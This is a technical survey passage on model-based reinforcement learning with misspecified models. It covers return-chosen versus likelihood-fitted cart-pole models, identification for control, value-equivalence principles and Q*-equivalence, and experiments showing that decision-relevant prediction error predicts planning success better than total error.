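In the second test, wind pushed down on the pole with force $f$, tipping it further once it leaned. The model class was the standard cart-pole equations without wind, and its three adjustable parameters were the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length. A little random noise was also added to the angle at each step, which these equations could not represent either. The reward for each step was 1 for a perfectly upright pole and fell to 0 at a lean of 12 degrees, where the episode ended, so the return over 500 steps could not exceed 500. The training data came from 10,000 episodes of random pushes.

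| Wind force $f$ | Likelihood fit | Return-chosen model | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 283 | 384 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 127 | 142 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The likelihood-fitted model's return held up in a weak wind but dropped sharply, by about 410, as the wind force rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The true model's return fell by 51 over the same range.

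We can estimate from these scores how much of the loss came from each kind of bias if we treat the true model's score as the best possible. This is only approximately right, because the planner divides the states into a grid. At a force of 0.2, the likelihood fit scored 262 less than the true model. Another model in the class scored 205 more than the likelihood fit, so the learning bias was at least 205 and the representational bias at most 57. At 0.3, the learning bias was at least 342 out of a total loss of 370. Most of the loss came from the method of selecting the model, even though the class had only three parameters and left out the wind.

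At a force of 0.1, the likelihood fit was ahead by only 7, about two standard errors. It was already close to the true model, so a search using noisy estimates of return could improve on it only a little and might do worse.

More data did not help the likelihood fit. At a force of 0.2, its return stayed near 175 from 50 episodes to 20,000. The return-chosen model had a return of 289 with 50 episodes, 372 with 100 and 387 with 20,000. The return of a large table fitted by maximum likelihood rose from 52 to 248 over the same range, and the table needed about 50,000 episodes to match the true model. With that much data, the table would be the better choice, because the return-chosen model's return stayed about 60 below the true model's.

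### A real pole in flowing water

The plate in flowing water was a real system, unlike the two simulations, where Joseph and colleagues had added the missing effects themselves. The plate was 20 cm tall and stood in a channel 22 cm wide, and the current tended to turn it downstream like a weather vane. They again used the standard cart-pole equations, with two masses and a length, as their model class, though these equations describe a pole in air.

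The log contained 316 episodes, about 45 minutes of data, from various hand-designed controllers, none of which had kept the plate pointing upstream for more than a few seconds. Joseph and colleagues then ran each learned controller ten times, for at most ten seconds per trial. With only 50 episodes of data, the controller from the return-chosen model balanced the plate for 2.3 seconds on average, against 1.7 for the controller from the likelihood fit. With 150 episodes, the averages were 6.3 and 1.0 seconds. With all 316, the controller from the return-chosen model lasted the full ten seconds in every trial, while the controller from the likelihood fit averaged 0.8 seconds and one from a large table averaged 1.1.

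This is the strongest of the three results because the misspecification was real and the logged controllers were all bad. But all ten trials ran the same controller, so they don't measure how often the search would succeed with a different log of the same size.

### Limits of the search

The search is practical only for models with very few parameters. To test a change to one parameter, the planner has to compute a complete new policy, on a grid of 45,000 cells in the simulated cart-pole. One pass over three parameters takes at least six new policies, and one pass over a neural network with 100,000 weights would take at least 200,000. The search makes many passes. Later methods that train networks for return therefore use gradients, which adjust all the weights at once.

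The engineer also has to choose the distance that decides which logged transition is "closest". In the two simulations, Joseph and colleagues divided the difference in each state variable by that variable's range, summed the results, and excluded transitions with a different action. In the water experiment, where the motor had 21 possible commands, they added the difference between commands to the sum. Any distractor in the state would count as much as the angle of the pole, so the method would stitch together transitions that match on irrelevant variables. This problem goes away as the log becomes dense, whereas more data does not fix the similar problem that squared error has with distractors.

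With little data, the search can also overfit. It compares many policies using noisy estimates of their return and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which may be the one whose return was most overestimated. Joseph, Velez and Roy (2014), in *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledged that maximising estimated return performs poorly with little data. They arrange the possible policies in nested classes of increasing size and maximise a lower bound on the return, which subtracts a larger penalty for a larger class. With few episodes, the penalty restricts the choice to a small class, and larger classes become worthwhile as data accumulate. On three simulated problems, including an inverted pendulum, this did much better with small logs than maximising estimated return over the largest class. Joseph's doctoral thesis, *Decision making in the presence of complex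 dynamics from limited, batch data* (2014), combines selecting models by estimated return with letting the class grow with the data.

Measuring the return on the real system also avoids the unreliable estimates. *Goal-Driven Dynamics Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Bansal, Calandra and colleagues, 2017) does this with linear models of nonlinear systems. The method picks a linear model, computes the best controller for it, runs the controller on the real system and records the cost. It then fits a statistical model of how the cost depends on the linear model's parameters, and uses this to pick the next candidate. In a simulation where a simple car had to reach a given position and heading, the linear model had 15 parameters. Starting from random values, the method came within 10 per cent of the lowest achievable cost after about 100 runs. It doesn't need a log or a distance, but every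 candidate must be run on the real system, and a bad one might damage a robot.

### Precursors in control engineering

Control engineers had met the same problem earlier. They call the fitting of a model to data system identification, and Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, describes how, until the late 1980s, they usually identified a model first and then designed a controller as if the model were the true system. Gevers illustrates what is wrong with this by an example inspired by a 1989 article by Skelton on model error. The true system and the model are

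$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = u,$$

where $u$ is the input and $y$ the output. As a predictor, the model is absurd. Under a constant input of 1, the true output settles at 1 while the predicted output grows forever. But suppose the controller is $u = K(r - y)$, which pushes the output towards a target $r$ with strength $K$. With $K = 100$, the true output settles at 99 per cent of the target and the model predicts 100 per cent, and both get there at nearly the same speed. With $K = 1$, the true output reaches only half the target, while the model still predicts all of it. Whether the model is good enough therefore depends on the controller.

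This is circular, because the engineer designs the controller from the model. In the early 1990s, several groups responded by repeating a cycle in which they ran the current controller on the real system, fitted a new model to the data, and designed a new controller from that model. The data then come from conditions close to those the next controller will operate in, and the engineer can filter them to make the model most accurate at the frequencies that matter for control. The process industries quickly adopted the idea, for instance in a sugar cane mill. Gevers reports that most of the improvement usually came after the first round.

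These schemes still minimise a prediction error, although it is weighted for control. They generally don't converge to the best control performance that the model class allows, so some learning bias remains. Reward-based model search avoids this in principle because it compares models by their returns. *Smart Predict-Then-Control* (2025) combines the two approaches by fitting a model for prediction and then refining it based on the control actions it leads to.

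Recent theory confirms that a misspecified model class can severely degrade control, even in linear systems. According to *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), the maximum-likelihood model's remaining error may lie in a direction that especially affects the control cost. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes a worse case, in which no fixed linear feedback rule derived from the fitted models stabilises the true system. The infinite-horizon cost is then infinite, even with unlimited data.

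## Models that predict wrongly and still give the right decisions

In Gevers's example, a model whose output grew forever was still good enough for designing a strong controller. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues worked out when the same can happen in reinforcement learning in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Many planners use a model only to compute Bellman updates, so two models that give the same updates lead them to the same decisions, however much the models' predictions differ.

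### The definition and an example

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Bellman update takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state and computes

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

Let $\hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update computed with the model's rewards and probabilities. Now choose some policies, collected in a set $\Pi$, and some functions of this kind, collected in a set $\mathcal{V}$. Grimm and colleagues call the model value-equivalent to the environment for that choice if

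$$\hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The functions may be true value functions, a planner's early estimates or arbitrary functions. A model can be equivalent for one choice of the two sets but not for another.

Suppose the agent is in state A, where its only action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to state B, which is worth 10, or state C, which is worth 0. The model predicts that the action always leads to state D, which is worth 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true update for A is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) = 4.5$, and the model's update is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The model gives probability zero to every transition the agent will observe from A, so a maximum-likelihood fit would rule it out after one observation. Yet a planner that uses these values makes decisions as good with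 this model as with the true dynamics.

The model is no longer equivalent once we add a second function that also assigns 10 to B and 0 to C, but assigns 9 to D. For this function, the true update is still 4.5, while the model's is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

We can also work out which models are equivalent for both functions. Let $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_D$ be a model's probabilities for the three states. The model matches the first function if $10p_B + 5p_D = 5$, which holds for any $p_D$ from 0 to 1 as long as B and C share the remaining probability equally. It also matches the second function if $10p_B + 9p_D = 5$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p_D = 0$, which leaves $p_B = p_C = 0.5$, so only the true model matches both functions.

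### Why the set of equivalent models shrinks

Each additional policy or function adds equations that an equivalent model must satisfy, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. To prove this, take the policy that always chooses action $a$ and the function that is 0 everywhere. The update is then $R(s,a)$, so an equivalent model must have the right rewards for $a$. Next take the function that is 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. The update is now $R(s,a) + \gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$, so the model must also have the right probability of moving to $s'$. Repeating this for every action and every next state determines the whole model.

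The proof uses only one policy per action and about as many functions as there are states. More would be redundant. If the reward is known, a model that gives the right updates for two functions also gives the right updates for every weighted sum of them. Grimm and colleagues show that with $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them redundant, the equivalent transition models form a set of dimension at most

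$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. One of their test tasks has 68 states and 4 actions, so a full table of its dynamics contains $67 \times 68 \times 4 = 18{,}224$ free numbers. If a model has to match ten functions for every policy, the bound still allows 15,776 dimensions of freedom.

### When the class does not contain the true model

Only the true model is equivalent for all policies and functions, so a misspecified class contains no such model. The class may still contain a model that is equivalent for the policies and functions the planner uses, but maximum likelihood may not select it. Even if no model in the class is exactly equivalent for those policies and functions, fitting the Bellman updates can lead to better decisions than fitting the transitions.

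Grimm and colleagues show this in an example with three states and two actions. The agent earns 1 each time it enters state 1. From states 2 and 3 it always moves to state 1. From state 1, action $a$ leads straight back to state 1 with probability 0.6 and action $b$ does so with probability 0.4, so $a$ is better. Always choosing $a$ earns a reward on 71 per cent of steps, compared with 62.5 per cent for always choosing $b$. The model class contains only next-state distributions that give states 1 and 3 the same probability.

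| Probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Model fitted to the updates | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

For action $a$, maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 right and splits the rest equally between the other two states. This puts the predicted chance of returning to state 1 at only 0.3, so the planner chooses $b$. The model in the last row minimises the squared error in the updates for a single function, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. It predicts a 0.5 chance of returning, the highest the model class allows, so the planner correctly chooses $a$. This model is a much worse predictor, because it gives probability zero to the transition to state 2, which occurs 40 per cent of the time.

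One function is enough in this example because states 2 and 3 lead to the same next state for the same reward, so they have equal values under every policy. Any function that gives them equal values is a weighted sum of the chosen function and a constant, and every model gives the correct expected value for a constant because its probabilities sum to 1. A planner that starts with all values at zero produces only functions of this kind. If action $a$ returned to state 1 with a probability of 0.5 or less, the class would contain an exactly equivalent model, and its values would be right for every policy.

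### Experiments with capacity-limited models

Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting on three tasks. In Four Rooms, the agent moves through a gridworld of 68 squares towards a rewarding corner, and 10 per cent of its moves go in a different direction, chosen at random. In Catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. The third task was a version of cart-pole with three actions (left, right and no push), in which the reward is the cosine of the pole's angle. For each task, they recorded a million transitions under random actions, fitted both kinds of model to the same data, planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy performed in the real environment.

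They limited the models' capacity by restricting the rank of their transition matrices. In a model of rank $k$, each state leads to one of $k$ intermediate groups with learned probabilities, and the group alone determines the distribution over next states. In a rank-10 model of Four Rooms, the predictions for all 68 squares under a given action are mixtures of the same ten distributions. For cart-pole, they used neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and similarly restricted the rank of the weight matrices.

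Averaged over 30 runs, the models fitted to the updates led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models on all three tasks. The advantage was largest at low rank, as the theory predicts, because a model with enough capacity can satisfy both criteria at once.

The choice of functions affects how much these results prove. In one set of experiments, on Four Rooms and Catch, Grimm and colleagues used the exact value functions of randomly chosen policies. A learning agent would not have this information, so part of the advantage may come from it. In another set, they used functions that don't require it. For Catch, they grouped similar states into clusters and used one function per cluster, equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside. For cart-pole, they used five neural networks with random weights, drawing new ones at every training step. The models fitted to the updates still did better. However,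 random networks respond to distractors as much as to the angle of the pole, which may be why Nikishin and colleagues found that this method failed on cart-pole as soon as they added distractors to the state.

### Matching only the values of policies

A model that is equivalent for all functions has to be perfect, but most functions are not the value function of any policy. In Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, the requirement is only that each policy have the same value in the model as in the environment:

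$$\hat V^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

This is the limit of a series of conditions that require the model to give the right result after $k$ Bellman updates in a row instead of one. As $k$ grows, the result depends less on the starting function, and in the limit it depends only on the policy. The engineer then only has to choose a set of policies.

Many models can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. A small version of an example from the paper has two states, A and B, and one action. The agent alternates between the states, earning 1 when it leaves A and 0 when it leaves B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth 5.26 and B is worth 4.74. Suppose a model gets every transition and reward wrong by predicting that the agent never moves and earns 0.526 per step in A and 0.474 in B. Over an infinite horizon, these discounted rewards still add up to the correct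 values, 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B.

If a model gives the right value to every deterministic policy, its best policy is also the best in the environment. If another deterministic policy earned more in the environment, it would also earn more in the model, because the model gives both policies their true values. That contradicts the first policy being the model's best. Leaving any policy out of $\Pi$ generally loses this guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

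Grimm and colleagues trained such models on a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. In one model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the environment does not allow, but the errors cancelled out in the values. They also fitted models of limited rank, some to the values of deterministic policies and others to the values of policies that may choose actions at random. Matching only deterministic policies is the weaker requirement, and it led to better planning as the rank decreased. The training values came from the real environment, as in the earlier experiments with true value functions, and covered 100,000 policies for each model.

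Proper value equivalence can also let a model ignore distractors. Suppose the state consists of a relevant part $x$ and a distractor $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model can then predict $x$ correctly, predict the same $y$ every time, and still be properly value-equivalent. For Freed and colleagues' self-driving car, $y$ might be the leaves beside the road.

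The optimality guarantee requires the model to match the deterministic policies in $\Pi$, including one that brakes whenever the leaves move. The value of that policy depends on the leaves, so the model cannot ignore distractors and keep the guarantee unless the planner considers only policies that ignore them too.

### Matching only Q*

Nikishin and colleagues avoid this conflict with a weaker condition. They call two models $Q^*$-equivalent if both give the same result when they update $Q^*$. For a model to be $Q^*$-equivalent to the environment, it has to satisfy

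$$Q^*(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

for every state and action. Any model has exactly one set of action values that its own updates leave unchanged, so if $Q^*$ satisfies the equation, a planner that solves the model completely will arrive at $Q^*$ and act optimally. The model can predict any value it likes for a distractor, because $Q^*$ does not depend on distractors.

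As an illustration, Nikishin and colleagues trained a model of an environment with two states and two actions. The environment is random and the trained model is deterministic, but both have the same $Q^*$. A simpler environment of the same size shows how this is possible. In state B, both actions earn nothing and the agent stays there forever. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1, or gamble. Gambling also earns 1, but half the time it leads to B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth 10 if the agent always stays, B is worth 0, and

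$$Q^*(\text{A},\text{gamble}) = 1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) = 5.5.$$

A deterministic model might predict that gambling always leads to B with a reward of 5.5. Its value for gambling is then $5.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 5.5$, which is correct because the wrong reward compensates for the wrong transition. If all its other predictions are correct, the model has the same $Q^*$ as the environment. If it had to use the true reward of 1, a deterministic prediction would make gambling worth either 10 or 1 instead of 5.5.

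However, the model is wrong about other policies. An agent that gambles whenever it can has a true value of $1/(1 - 0.45) = 1.82$ in state A, but the model's estimate is 5.5. This error doesn't harm a planner that finds the best policy, but it might mislead one that compares only a few candidates. The model would also be of little use for a task with a different reward, because its transitions work only in combination with its distorted rewards.

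### How much a limited agent should model

An agent with little capacity may have to accept a model that is only approximately equivalent. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) use rate-distortion theory to study how much information about the environment such an agent needs. Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that studies how far data can be compressed for a given loss of quality.

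The agent begins with a probability distribution over possible environments and refines it as it learns. Instead of trying to identify the true environment $M$, it aims for a simplified one, $\tilde M$. The distortion $d(M, \tilde M)$ measures what the simplification costs. It is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over all states and over the chosen policies and functions. The rate is the smallest amount of information about $M$ that $\tilde M$ can contain while keeping the expected distortion within a limit $D$:

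$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min_{\tilde M} \; I(M; \tilde M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(M,\tilde M)\big] \le D.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The simplified environment must be exactly value-equivalent if $D = 0$, but it need not contain any information if $D$ is very large.

Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an agent that acts in many environments at once, where the rewards in the $n$-th environment are at most $1/n$. An agent that tries to learn everything puts as much effort into the thousandth environment as into the first. An agent with a moderate $D$ can ignore all but the first few, and it doesn't need to know in advance which ones matter.

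Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, repeats the following steps in every episode:

1. Compute the simplification that achieves the rate $\mathcal{R}(D)$ for the agent's current beliefs.
2. Draw a possible environment at random from those beliefs.
3. Draw a simplified version of it.
4. Find the best policy for the simplified version and follow it for one episode.
5. Update the beliefs with what happened.

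An older method, posterior sampling, leaves out the simplification and plans for the drawn environment itself.

Arumugam and Van Roy bound the expected regret, which is the total return that the agent loses compared with the best policy. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K\, \mathcal{R}(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

The first term is the reward lost while learning the simplified environment. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the loss per episode shrinks. The second term is the permanent loss from simplifying, at most $2H\sqrt{D}$ per episode. With 100 steps per episode, keeping this loss to at most 1 requires $\sqrt{D} \le 0.005$, so the updates can be off by only about half a per cent of the largest one-step reward. If the agent's capacity is instead fixed at a certain number of bits, that number replaces $\mathcal{R}(D)$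 in the bound, and $D$ becomes the smallest distortion achievable with that many bits.

The same approach works if the distortion measures only differences in $Q^*$, and the agent may then have much less to learn. A table of $Q^*$ has one entry for each state, action and time step, while a table of the dynamics has one for each pair of states and each action. For exact equivalence in a finite environment, matching the updates for all policies gives a regret bound proportional to the number of states, while matching $Q^*$ gives one proportional to the square root of that number. With 10,000 states and 100 steps per episode, the bound for $Q^*$ is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

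These results are still far from a practical method. The constant $\bar\Gamma$ limits how much regret the agent may suffer for each unit of information it gains, and Arumugam and Van Roy assume, but do not prove, that such a limit exists. They also leave open how to compute the simplification in large environments. The agent must maintain beliefs about the full environment before it can simplify them, so the capacity limit applies only to the model it plans with.

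### Does the definition presuppose the answer?

One objection is that these criteria are circular. Checking whether a model is $Q^*$-equivalent requires $Q^*$, and an agent that has $Q^*$ can already act optimally without a model. Checking proper value equivalence likewise requires the values of policies, which the agent was supposed to compute with the model.

The objection does not apply to the many agents that represent values as weighted sums of fixed features, such as the cluster functions that Grimm and colleagues used for Catch. If the reward is known and a model gives the right updates for each feature, it gives the right updates for every value function the agent can represent. With 50 features, the model needs to match only 50 functions, which are fixed before the agent learns any values. But if the features include distractors, the model has to predict those too. A neural network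 that learns its own features has no fixed set of functions for the model to match.

Otherwise, the agent can learn the values and the model together, using its current estimate $v$ in place of the unknown $V^\pi$. Grimm and colleagues prove that this is sound if the estimate improves. For any numbers of steps $k$ and $n$,

$$\big\lVert V^\pi - \hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k V^\pi \big\rVert \;\le\; (\gamma^k + \gamma^n)\,\lVert V^\pi - v \rVert + \big\lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi^n v - \hat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v \big\rVert,$$

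where the bars denote the largest difference in any state, and the exponents the number of updates in a row. The left side is zero exactly when the model gives $\pi$ its true value. The last term compares updates of the estimate $v$, so the agent can approximate it from recorded transitions. As $v$ approaches $V^\pi$, the other term on the right disappears.

Early in training, however, the bound guarantees little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five steps each, an estimate that is off by 10 adds about 19 to the right side. The model may then fit the wrong values, and a planner that uses it may be slow to correct them.

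MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by tree search, learns its values and its model together in this way. The model predicts rewards, values and the search's choice of moves, without having to predict the next screen. Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption and with some simplifications, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on the error in the value of its current policy. But a model that gives the right value for one policy may give the wrong value for a better one, so they also stored the value functions of earlier policies and trained the model to match them. On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, this improved the final scores overall ($p = 0.044$ in a test across games). The average score rose from 151,639 to 571,829 in Road Runner but fell from 79,425 to 54,093 in Wizard of Wor.

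## Errors on relevant and irrelevant inputs

Value equivalence separates prediction errors that change a planner's values from errors that don't. Most learned models make both kinds, and we can't tell from the theory how much harm each does in practice. Wang and colleagues tested this in a gridworld small enough that they could calculate exactly how much each input (one of the numbers that make up the state) matters.

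### Defining relevance

Wang and colleagues measure the relevance of input $j$ by changing that input, leaving all the others alone, and calculating how much the optimal value changes:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}_s\,\big|V^*(s_{\oplus j}) - V^*(s)\big|.$$

Here $s_{\oplus j}$ is the state $s$ with only input $j$ changed, and the average runs over a sample of states. An input has zero relevance if changing it never affects the best return the agent can expect.

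Because $V^*$ depends on the reward, an input may be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another, even in the same environment. An input may also matter only at certain times. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give the example of a taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The destination doesn't affect where the taxi should go until the passenger is on board.

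Jong and Stone call an input "policy irrelevant" in a state if some optimal policy takes the same action there regardless of the input's value. The destination is irrelevant in this sense until the pickup, but it is relevant from the start under Wang and colleagues' definition, because each step gives a reward of −1 and a more distant destination therefore lowers $V^*$.

An agent that ignores every policy-irrelevant input may learn the wrong values. In a toy example from Jong and Stone, the agent moves twice. The first move either earns 0 and leads to a state where the best second move earns 3, or earns 1 and leads to a state where the best second move earns 1. The same second move is best in both states, so the input that distinguishes them is policy irrelevant. But an agent that ignores this input assigns both states the same value, so it takes the immediate 1 and ends up with a total of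 2 instead of 3.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes a gridworld in which the relevant inputs depend on what the agent has to preserve. The agent needs a colour and both coordinates to preserve $Q^*$, only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value, and only one coordinate to preserve the best action alone. But planning with that one coordinate gives a suboptimal policy.

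### Moving the error while keeping its total constant

Wang and colleagues' gridworld is an 8-by-8 board divided by a wall with a single door. The agent must pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps, for a reward of 1. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps. The state has twelve inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Six are relevant, with these shares of the total relevance:

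- the agent's two coordinates (0.29 and 0.21);
- the key's two coordinates (0.15 and 0.11);
- whether the agent is carrying the key (0.15);
- whether the door is open (0.10).

The other six are distractors with zero relevance: a colour bit that stays fixed for the whole episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues made models by adding Gaussian noise to each prediction of the true dynamics, rather than by training them. They set the noise level separately for the relevant inputs and the distractors. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so the noise accumulates. Eight levels of relevant noise and six levels of distractor noise gave 48 models, and the agent played 300 episodes with each.

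The planner was always the same, a form of model predictive control. It used the model to predict the outcome of each of the 256 sequences of four moves, rounded the predicted coordinates to the nearest cell, and looked up the exact $V^*$ of the resulting state in a table.

Total error is the squared error averaged over all twelve inputs and ten predicted steps. Decision-relevant prediction error weights each input by its relevance instead, with the weights scaled to sum to 1:

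$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Episodes successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on distractors only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant inputs | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |
| Heavy noise on distractors only | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The agent's success rate differed by 60 percentage points between two models with almost the same total error. The agent did as well with the model in the last row as with the true dynamics, even though that model had twelve times the total error of the one that failed.

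Wang and colleagues then added seven trained networks to the 48 noise models and calculated rank correlations between error and success, which are −1 if success always falls as error rises and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Across all 55 models, the correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Among the 48 noise models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. In a test with 24 noise models, giving all six relevant inputs equal weight worked just as well as using precise weights.

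The correlation of −0.98 covers 48 models but effectively compares only eight levels of relevant noise. The planner does not use the predicted distractors, so noise on them cannot change a decision, and the success rate was identical at all six levels of distractor noise. The correlation therefore shows little more than that success never rose from one level of relevant noise to the next. The more informative results are how badly total error ranked the models and how success fell as relevant noise increased.

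### Why success stays flat and then collapses

Small errors do no harm because the planner rounds coordinates. If the agent is in the middle of a cell, a prediction that is off by less than half a cell still rounds to that cell, so the planner looks up the right value. Wang and colleagues prove that if every prediction along the planned paths rounds correctly, the planner chooses the same actions as with a perfect model.

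The noise never exceeded 0.35 of a cell per step, but it accumulates. If the noise at each step is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error after four steps has standard deviation $2\sigma$. The middle column of this table gives the resulting estimate of how often one position coordinate rounds to the wrong cell after a four-move search, ignoring the walls.

| Noise per step, in cells | Estimated chance of a wrong cell | Episodes successful |
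|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 21% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 46% |
| 0.35 | 48% | 37% |

A single misplaced coordinate can reverse the ranking of two moves because good and bad moves differ little in value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, being one step further from the goal lowers the value by at most 0.01.

The same estimate explains why deeper search makes relevant errors more harmful. At a noise level of 0.25, the chance of a wrong cell is about 5% after one step, 16% after two and 32% after four. When Wang and colleagues varied the search depth between one, two and four moves, relevant noise did more harm at greater depths, while distractor noise did none at any depth. However, their planner had little to gain from deeper search, because looking one move ahead already finds the best action when the values are exact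 and the model is correct. A planner with only rough value estimates may need to search deeper, but the accumulating error would offset some of the benefit.

### A second task in the same gridworld

To show that relevance depends on the task, Wang and colleagues designed a second task in which the colour bit determines which of two goals is active. Entering the inactive goal ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared a model with noise on the colour bit to one with equally strong noise on the bit that flips at every step. The model with the noisy colour bit was slightly more accurate, with a total error of 0.310 compared with 0.333.

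In the first task, the agent succeeded in 97% of episodes with either model. In the second, it succeeded in 97% with noise on the flipping bit but in only 82% with noise on the colour bit. Of the 240 episodes with the noisy colour bit, 35 ended at the wrong goal and 8 ran out of time. Neither model changed between tasks, so no single error score could have ranked them correctly for both.

Wang and colleagues placed the two goals at different distances from the door so that the colour would affect the optimal value. If the distances were equal, changing the colour while the agent stood in the doorway would reverse the direction the agent should take but leave $V^*$ the same. The colour would then be irrelevant under their definition in the state where the agent has to use it. The definition has the opposite fault in the taxi example, where the destination counts as relevant before it can affect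 any action.

### Trained networks

The results are much less clear-cut for the seven trained networks. These all had the same architecture but differed in their training data or in how the loss weighted different errors. Most of the data came from random moves, and the rest came from a near-optimal policy.

| Training loss | Transitions | Episodes successful | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
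|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs weighted equally | 20,000 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Key pickup and door opening weighted more | 20,000 | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Relevant inputs weighted less | 20,000 | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Relevant inputs weighted more | 20,000 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant inputs only | 20,000 | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| All inputs weighted equally | 12,000 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
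| All inputs weighted equally | 4,000 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |

Neither measure ranked these seven networks reliably. Both correlated with success at +0.43, so networks with larger errors tended to do better, although with so few networks this could easily be chance. The network trained only on the relevant inputs had the lowest error on both measures but was by far the worst for planning.

According to Wang and colleagues, the network failed because its predictions drifted. It still received all twelve inputs, but its loss ignored the six distractors, so its predictions for them could take any value. When the planner fed a prediction back in to look another step ahead, the network received inputs unlike any in its training data. A network that neither received nor predicted the distractors would avoid this problem, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

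Drift alone doesn't explain why the decision-relevant error was so low, since Wang and colleagues measured it over ten steps, with predictions fed back into the model in the same way. They point out that both measures average over the actions of the policy that collected the data. But a planner evaluates every possible action, including many that this policy would rarely take.

### A rare event that averages hide

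An average error can also hide a mistake about a single event. Wang and colleagues trained another network, not among the seven, on 12,000 transitions from random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average squared error on the carrying input was 0.070, slightly better than the 0.080 of a network trained on the mixed data. But when the agent reached the key, the network predicted a carrying value of 0.19 instead of 1. The door opens only if this value is above 0.5, so it stayed shut in every sequence the planner considered, and the goal looked unreachable. The agent moved back and forth near the wall and never succeeded.

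The error at the pickup was about 0.67, but if pickups make up one transition in a thousand, this adds less than 0.001 to the average error. Weighting the carrying input more heavily may not help much, since nearly all of the extra weight goes to transitions in which nothing happens to the key. Giving more weight to the pickup and the door opening cut the error at these events by two-thirds in the main set of networks. That network had the highest success rate of the seven, though its 4-point lead over equal weighting is within the margin of error.

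The problem also occurs outside small gridworlds. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks and found that its failures were concentrated in states and actions with little training data. In an unfamiliar maze, for instance, it might reconstruct the walls of a different maze from its training data. They reduced such errors by sampling all tasks equally often, so that tasks with long recordings no longer dominated the training.

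### What the planner was given

Giving the planner the exact value of every relevant state guarantees that errors on distractors are harmless, which favours Wang and colleagues' thesis. They acknowledge that a learned reward model or value function may respond to distractors, so errors in predicting distractors could also affect decisions.

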